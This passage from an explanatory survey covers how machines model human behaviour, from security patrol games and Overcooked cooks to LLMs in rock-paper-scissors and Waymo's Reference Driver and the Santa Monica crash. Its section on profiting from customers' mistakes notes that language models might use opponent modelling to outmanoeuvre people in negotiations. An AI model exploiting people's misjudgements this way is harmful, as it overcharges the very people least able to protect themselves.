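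Schedules built on the new model beat MATCH in 13 of 22 sets and lost in one. When the players were 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, the margin over MATCH was narrower, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 13 draws. The experts chose somewhat more rationally than the online workers but were far from perfect. In a larger game with 24 targets, the new model won 8 and lost 3 with its old weights, and won 11 and lost 1 after the researchers re-estimated them.

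Nguyen and colleagues also added the weighted sum to MATCH and used the new model to tune its limit on losses. The modelling approach then led by only 5 wins to 3. The best robust method now contained a model of people too, so the experiments favour combining the two approaches over choosing between them. Quantal response is still used in this field. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) uses it in planning how to deceive attackers, to guard against a wrong model of them.

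### Learning from copies of oneself

In self-play, a program trains with copies of itself that share its conventions, which prepares it poorly for working with people. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game, through self-play and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. The hint worked between copies of the program, but no human partner would have guessed its meaning.

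To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it to a counter for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a neural network to imitate people, and the other half to train a second imitator that stood in for a human partner in tests.

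Programs trained by self-play scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. A program that had trained with the first imitator did much better, although that imitator was crude and sometimes got stuck walking into its partner. The program trained with the imitator had a smaller advantage with real people, scoring higher in most kitchens and significantly higher in some.

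A model of people didn't always help. A planner that searched for the best sequence of moves benefited only when the researchers gave it the exact model of its partner. With a slightly wrong model, the planner could get stuck and do much worse, because it relied so heavily on the model that errors in the model led to bad plans.

Later work has tried to prepare programs for a wider range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how imitators and the people in the original recordings divided the work between two cooks in three kitchens. Some people divided it in ways that none of the imitators did, so a program can do well with every imitator and still fail with a person.

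*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program on several conventions, or ways of sharing the work. In one kitchen layout, people scored higher with the program than with an expert human partner. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and was found in a single layout, but it shows that a program can match a good human partner without first learning to imitate people.

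Diplomacy is a harder test because it mixes cooperation with betrayal. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres and submit their orders at the same time. A player usually needs a neighbour's help to advance. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an earlier program that learned by self-play alone. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

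Their solution is to keep the program's play close to human habits. They first train a network to imitate recorded games, which gives each action a a human probability τ(a). The planner then estimates the value Q(a) of each action and, once its calculation settles, chooses with probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

If τ is the same for every action, this is ordinary quantal response with β = 1/λ. The weight λ sets how closely the program keeps to human habits. Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and a rare one 10%, but the rare move is worth 1 point more. With λ = 10, the program chooses the rare move 11% of the time. This rises to 23% with λ = 1 and 94% with λ = 0.2.

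The program assumes that the other players have a range of λ values and that they expect the same of it. It then plays with a low λ itself, so it predicts that its opponents will play fairly like humans and responds with stronger moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of their program in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they came first and third in a rating of playing strength. Since nobody knew which player was the program, the tournament doesn't show how the program would fare once people had learned its style.

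### Language models as opponents

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models, which learn from human writing, play rock-paper-scissors as people do. The human data came from an existing dataset of 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 simple programs, or bots. Most of the bots' moves followed a pattern, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Four language models played the same bots, making 90,000 choices each.

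A minimax player would have won a third of the rounds against every bot. People won more than that against the simpler bots, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 did even better and detected the patterns much sooner. Among the bots with fixed patterns, people performed at chance against the three most complex, while these three models did so only against the most complex one. A smaller open model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

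To find out why, Wang and colleagues had an AI system write thousands of short programs and keep the simplest ones that predicted each player's moves well. The program that predicted people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 tracked longer patterns. If an opponent always plays rock, then paper, then scissors, a player who tracks the order can predict every move, but one who only counts moves can't, because each appears a third of the time.

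These programs are only plausible accounts of how the players decided. But a program fitted to people predicted the language models' choices less accurately than programs fitted to those models did, and the reverse was also true. A bargaining system that expects a person to reason as it does would therefore probably overestimate the person's reasoning.

Models that are better at spotting patterns don't always do better against people. Huang and colleagues entered 20 models in beauty contests against recorded human players. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason step by step, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the most wins, at 17% of contests, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. Whether 17% is a good result depends on group size, since an average player in a group of ten would win 10% of the time. Centaur, which was trained to predict people's choices and so imitates typical players, won only 4%.

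### Language models as test customers

Some market research firms now use language models in place of people, because asking a model about a new price is quick and cheap. Economists have also tried using them in place of human participants in experiments. Wang and colleagues urge caution about conclusions drawn this way.

The errors are still large. In Huang and colleagues' tests, errors in predicting the distribution of a population's answers were, on average, at least 4.6 times what chance variation between samples of people would produce. Given a person's earlier rounds in a game, the best model missed their next choice by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. When the models saw only a person's behaviour in other games, the most accurate model for that task missed the person's first choice by 24.8 points.

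How much harm this does depends on the question. Suppose the amount people would pay for a bus pass follows a bell curve with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $20. Suppose also that a model gets the average right but shows only 60% of the real variation, which is typical of the leading general-purpose models. The price that maximizes revenue is about $40, and the simulation gives $39. A company that needed only the best price would hardly notice the error, but its revenue forecast would be about 16% too high.

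A city that relied on the simulation would badly underestimate how many people would go without a pass. At a price of $20, about 7 people in 100 would not buy one, but the simulation would show fewer than 1 in 100. This error matters because policies often exist for the sake of the few people at the edge of the distribution.

### When people respond to being predicted

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past behaviour reflect the policies people faced at the time, so a new policy based on those patterns may change them. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and it applies to every method in this section.

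Suppose 1,000 visitors to an online shop each fill a basket with $50 of goods, and 100 of them leave without paying. The shop's model correctly predicts that 30 of those 100 would come back for a $10 discount, so the offer brings in 30 × $40 = $1,200. Once customers hear about the offer, 200 who used to pay in full start leaving their baskets to get the discount, which costs the shop $2,000. The prediction was accurate until the shop acted on it, because the offer changed how customers behaved.

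Kar, Fang and colleagues observed something similar over several weeks in *A Game of Thrones*. People played poachers choosing where to set a snare on a map of 25 squares patrolled by nine rangers. The first round used a minimax patrol schedule. The researchers then fitted a model to the attacks, built a new schedule from it and invited the same people back, for five rounds in all. About 38 people completed all five rounds in each version of the experiment.

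In the second round, every schedule based on an existing model of people did significantly worse than repeating minimax. On one version of the map, the model that had seemed best in single games averaged −5.26, while minimax averaged −0.18. People had also adapted. Among those whose snare had succeeded, 75% chose a similar square next time, compared with 52% of those whose snare had failed.

The deeper problem was that the first round showed how people respond to only one schedule. The models then had to predict responses to a very different one, so more first-round data would not have helped. Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, accounted for past success and failure and gave this evidence less weight in early rounds, when people had seen few kinds of patrol. It beat minimax in the second round, though only slightly in that version (−0.10), and did best in every later round.

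The critique is therefore a strong argument against predicting far beyond the conditions in the data, but not against prediction altogether. Some features of behaviour lasted. People consistently underrated low and medium chances of meeting a ranger and overrated high ones, and the curve describing this barely changed from round to round. (It is the reverse of the pattern in prospect theory, so this feature may not carry over to other settings.)

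Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, makes a related case for economic theory. A flexible algorithm may predict better in the setting where it was trained, but a model of why people act as they do can be more valuable if it is roughly right in many settings. The shop's model had learned that people came back for a discount, but a model of shoppers who want to pay less would have predicted what happened next.

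### Profiting from customers' mistakes

A seller that can predict buyers' mistakes can profit from them. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people treat a 5% risk of loss as though it were about 11%. A fair price for insurance against a 5% chance of losing $200 is $10. If nothing else affects the decision, a typical customer would pay up to $22, with the extra $12 coming from misjudging the odds.

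Predicting individuals makes this worse. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who knows only the average acceptance rates earns the most on average by offering $5. If it identifies someone who accepts $1 nine times out of ten, it can offer them $1 and gain $8.10 on average instead of $4.90. The people most willing to accept a bad deal therefore get the worst offers. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models, which might use their skill at modelling opponents to outmanoeuvre people in negotiations.

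Competition offers some protection, because a rival could sell the same insurance for $12 and customers who compared prices would switch. But someone offered insurance at checkout usually sees only one price, and a rival gains little by telling people they don't need the product.

Whether a model of the customer does harm depends on whose gain the program maximizes. A shopping assistant could use the same model to warn its owner about the $22 policy. A penalty like the courtesy term for cars, which subtracts the customer's loss from the seller's reward, would cancel the reward from overcharging if it counted both sides' dollars equally. A car company may accept such a penalty to keep the goodwill of other road users, but a seller would give up $12 a sale, so someone else would probably have to impose the rule.

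The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban probably does not cover software that gets an ordinary adult to pay $12 too much for insurance, even if it makes the same sale a million times.

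## How models of people are tested and how accurate they must be

A simulation of customers can be good enough for setting the price of a bus pass but not for counting the people who would go without one. Likewise, a robot's model of people can be good enough for one decision and dangerous for another. Yet researchers usually score forecasts of people's movement in the same few ways, regardless of how the robot will use them.

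### Scoring a forecast

The commonest score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted positions and the real ones. For N predicted paths of T steps each, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) gives it as

ADE = (1 / NT) × Σ_n Σ_t ‖p̂_t(n) − p_t‖

where p̂_t(n) is the position that path n predicts at step t and p_t is the real position. The final displacement error counts only the last step. Because a road user might do several different things, many tests let a model submit six paths and score only the one that ends nearest the truth. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) also reports a miss rate, the share of cases in which none of the six ends within 2 m of the right place.

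Two other measures, likelihood and calibration, use the model's probabilities. Likelihood is the probability the model gave to what happened. Researchers usually report the average of its negative logarithm, so lower scores are better. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, events it gives a 10% chance should happen 10% of the time.

Suppose 100 people walk along a pavement beside a robot car's lane, and one of them steps into the road. Model A predicts that everyone will keep walking straight ahead. Model B responds to turned heads and slowing steps, which makes its forecasts for ordinary walkers less steady.

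| Average displacement error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 99 who carry on | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| The one who steps out | 1.50 m | 0.30 m |
| All 100 | 0.11 m | 0.20 m |

Model A's error is only slightly more than half of model B's, but a car that relied on model A would keep going as the person stepped out.

Likelihood can expose this kind of fault. If model A gives everyone a 1 in 10,000 chance of stepping out, it scores 0.092. A vaguer model that gives everyone a 2% chance scores 0.059, which is better because the measure heavily penalizes predictions that are nearly certain and wrong. Calibration on its own is a weaker test. A model that gives all 100 people a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the car decide whom to watch. None of these scores distinguishes stepping out in front of the car from stepping out behind it.

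### Small errors and bad driving

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better forecasts lead to better driving. The researchers used ten predictors, from a rule that everyone keeps a constant velocity to large neural networks, to control a simulated car in dense traffic. They tried two planners, one that treated the forecasts as certain and one that allowed for uncertainty, and scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness.

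Tran and colleagues found no strong correlation between a predictor's error on recorded traffic and how well the car drove, mainly because the drivers in a recording can't react. On the road, a forecast changes what the car does, which changes what other drivers do, and the predictor then has to forecast those reactions. When they measured the errors while each predictor was helping to drive the car, they found a strong correlation with driving performance. Computing time also mattered, since an accurate forecast is of little use if it arrives late.

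The simulated drivers' reactions came from another model, so the study can't show how large the effect is among real people. The safety score also counted how often the car came within 1 m of others, because one planner rarely caused collisions.

Researchers use the same distances to compare a car's own plans with the route a human driver took, and these can also mislead. In simulations described in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from trips that ended in a collision were typically 1.2 m from the human route, compared with 2.0 m for plans from completed trips. The faults were concentrated in the middle of the plans, about 2.5 seconds ahead, where a final displacement error would miss them. Adjusting the plans moved them by only centimetres relative to the human route but raised the driving scores of two systems by 16.5 and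 9.5 points.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between distance from the human route and driving score. The system closest to the human route had the second-worst driving score. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The evidence is stronger for a score that combined collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, which ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the full driving test did (a rank correlation of 0.90).

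Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and avoiding collisions had a correlation of 0.45. This doesn't mean progress is more important than safety, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, which left little difference to measure, and the full test penalized slow driving. The system with the best collision score came fifth overall because it was too slow.

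These findings seem to conflict with the Waymo study of neural networks by Baniodeh and colleagues, in which better forecasts went with better driving. Wang and colleagues suggest reconciling the results this way: forecasting and driving improve together within one family of networks, but this relationship doesn't hold between different designs. An engineer can therefore use forecasting error to tell whether more data has improved a network, but shouldn't use it alone to choose between a network and a goal-based model.

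### Accuracy where the outcome depends on it

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, propose basing a model's accuracy requirements on what makes the interaction succeed, rather than aiming for a lower average error. The interaction should be safe, efficient and satisfying for the person. The more this depends on some aspect of human behaviour, the more accurate that part of the model needs to be.

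In one kitchen example, a person and a robot made tea together. The robot needed a good model of how people interpret its movements, so that the person could quickly see what it was doing. It didn't need a model of how people move their arms, because the person could arrange their own movements. In another example, a robot unloaded a dish rack and handed the dishes to a person, and a model of the person's arm movements was essential.

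Markkula and Dogar suggest finding out what matters in a new setting by asking how far one could simplify some aspect of human behaviour before the outcome changed. For a car following another in a single lane, a fairly simple model of the driver ahead may be enough, as long as its speeds and braking stay within the usual human range. But if every simulated driver reacts promptly and brakes gently, a car that relies on the model won't drive defensively enough. The model must therefore include late reactions and hard braking, though it may not have to explain them. Lane changes require a much more detailed model, because drivers pursue consistent goals, signal what they intend and respond to other people's signals.

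The corridor example shows how much the required accuracy can vary within one encounter. With a 10% limit on the chance of a conflict, the robot had to wait if it estimated more than about an 11% chance that the person was heading for door B. Its first estimate was 50%, so an error of 30 percentage points would not have changed the decision. After one sideways step the estimate was 12%, and an error of one point could have changed the decision.

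Markkula and Dogar offer a convincing way to set priorities, but they don't say how accurate a particular model must be. They acknowledge that their lists of which aspects of behaviour matter are hypotheses, which researchers have to test by removing parts of a model and seeing whether interactions get worse. They also warn that a network trained on recordings doesn't reveal which aspects matter, so researchers can't tell whether it is fit for purpose until they have done that research.

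### An ideal driver as a yardstick

Engineers can also use models of people to evaluate an automated car after a crash or near-miss. They put a simulated human driver in the car's place and test whether a person would have done better. Markkula and Dogar mention a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that uses an attentive human driver as a benchmark in this way.

Waymo's earlier benchmark is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that the NIEON driver never gets tired or distracted, so no real driver is as consistent. Its reaction time starts when something violates the driver's expectations, and it varies with the situation. The response comes sooner if the surprise is sudden, as when the car ahead brakes hard, than if the danger builds slowly.

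Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used NIEON to re-examine fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They reconstructed the crashes and simulated what would have happened if either Waymo's software or NIEON had been driving the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. In 16 simulated conflicts:

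| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The difference in prevented collisions is only two cases, so it could easily be chance. The difference in injury risk looks more substantial, because the risk remaining with Waymo's software was less than half of that remaining with NIEON. Waymo had already announced the same percentages in 2022, before publication, so they describe software from several years ago.

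The comparison starts once a conflict has begun, so it leaves out much of the good driving that prevents conflicts. Waymo says that in the earlier work its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car about to turn. Leaving out such cases may understate the software's advantage in Chandler, but elsewhere it could hide a failure to slow down.

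### How the Reference Driver works

In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a fuller model, which Waymo calls the Reference Driver, or ReD. It is meant to reproduce when people react, whether they brake or swerve, and how they correct themselves as the situation changes (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*).

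The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people and animals act so as to avoid surprise. Surprise here means a departure from what someone both expects and prefers, so for a driver an approaching collision is very surprising. The simulated driver looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(value of the expected outcomes) − (value of the information gained)

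The first value is higher for plans that avoid collisions, keep a safe distance, stay in lane, maintain speed and don't need harsh steering or braking. The second is higher for plans that would reduce the driver's uncertainty.

The simulated driver sees how large another vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing, an effect psychologists call looming, instead of measuring distance and speed directly. For a vehicle of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the image grows at about w × v / d². At the same closing speed, a car's image therefore grows four times as fast at 25 m as at 50 m. The simulated driver doesn't detect growth below a certain rate, so it is late to recognize that a distant vehicle is braking.

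The model then simulates many possible paths for the other vehicle, using a particle filter. At first it gives more weight to paths that obey traffic rules, such as staying in lane. If the other driver breaks a rule, the model shifts weight to paths that keep breaking that rule, and its forecast becomes less certain. Surprise builds up as long as the current plan looks bad, and the simulated driver looks for a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold. The search covers a limited number of plans and may not find the best one. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other adds 0.2 seconds.

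In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise to replan and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so it began to brake after 1.4 seconds.

### How closely it matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human data from two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third without changing the settings:

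| Emergency | Human data | Used to adjust the model? | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Earlier analyses of simulator, field and real-world driving data | Yes | Reacts later when the gap is longer and brakes harder when the danger is more urgent, as people do |
| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three angles, in a British simulator | Yes | Similar outcomes and typical reaction times, but steers at least half a second late at the shallowest angle |
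| A car turns right into the driver's path without giving way | 26 people for each of two versions, in a Canadian simulator | No | Median reaction times mostly within 0.2 seconds |

The last row is the best evidence, because the researchers hadn't fitted the model to those drivers. Like the human drivers, the model avoided most collisions in the version of the emergency where the turning car started from rest, and often crashed in the version where that car never stopped. Its reaction times varied less than people's, probably because the same settings represented every driver.

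The researchers also removed parts of the model one at a time, much as Markkula and Dogar recommend. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model reacted too quickly and avoided every collision in the version of the right-turn emergency where people often crashed. Without the expectation that others follow the rules, it avoided nearly all of them. These limitations make the model behave more like a person, but they also make it an easier benchmark to beat.

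Removing the value of information from the model made little difference in the three emergencies. The researchers acknowledge that the model without it resembles a standard method of planning under uncertainty. The results therefore support the parts of the model about perception, expectations and delay more than they support active inference as a theory.

Published tests show that ReD resembles ordinary people in a simulator, although Waymo describes it as a benchmark for a "careful and competent human driver". When the oncoming car crossed at the middle angle, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans cut its crash rate to 51.6%. Comparing an automated car with the model in this scenario is a fair test of whether the car is better than people, but it sets a low standard for competence because the model usually crashes.

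The published model also handles only one other vehicle, which doesn't react to the driver being modeled. Schumann and colleagues have since extended it to two road users who respond to each other in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*. They say the original model would need more visual cues to represent how drivers notice a pedestrian stepping into the street. When the researchers used a learned predictor instead for the oncoming-car emergency, it matched people poorly, probably because such emergencies are rare in its training data.

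### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries.

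Five days later, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stated that the car had braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, and a car at that speed has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. If the figures are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a much worse injury.

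Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a model of this kind measures the response once the child is visible and ignores whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. There were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the drop-off or taken another route.

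A rough calculation supports this objection. Under steady braking, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. The robotaxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph, and in the same distance it could have stopped completely from about 16 mph, since 17² − 6² = 253 and the square root of 253 is 15.9. If it had been going even 2 mph slower when it detected the girl at the same distance, it might not have touched her. The modelled human, who reacts later, would have stopped from 9 mph, and so would have done better at that speed than the robotaxi did at 17 mph.

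It is less clear whether the robotaxi broke the speed limit. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. But a car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could have accelerated gently to 17 mph over that distance, so the published figures don't show whether the robotaxi was speeding.

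The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 28 January. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this question. The NTSB is investigating separately. In September 2026, its page on the crash still listed every aspect as under investigation and gave no probable cause.

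Waymo says that ReD can also show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. That would answer part of Koopman's objection, but all three emergencies that the researchers compared with human data tested how the driver responded to another vehicle's dangerous move. A convincing test would compare how fast the model and careful drivers pass a school at drop-off time, before any child appears.

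### Who builds the yardstick

Waymo has an interest in a benchmark that its cars can beat. Four of the seven researchers behind ReD work for the company, which uses the model to assess its own software. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo operated the car, built the model and announced the result before either investigation had reported.

This doesn't make the results wrong. The model of human responses passed peer review, and its failures are documented along with its successes. Waymo has also released ReD's research code for academic and other non-commercial use, so outside researchers can change its assumptions and see how the results change. To check the Santa Monica comparison, they would also need to know exactly how the girl and the car moved. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would also show what the girl was doing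 before she came out from behind the SUV.
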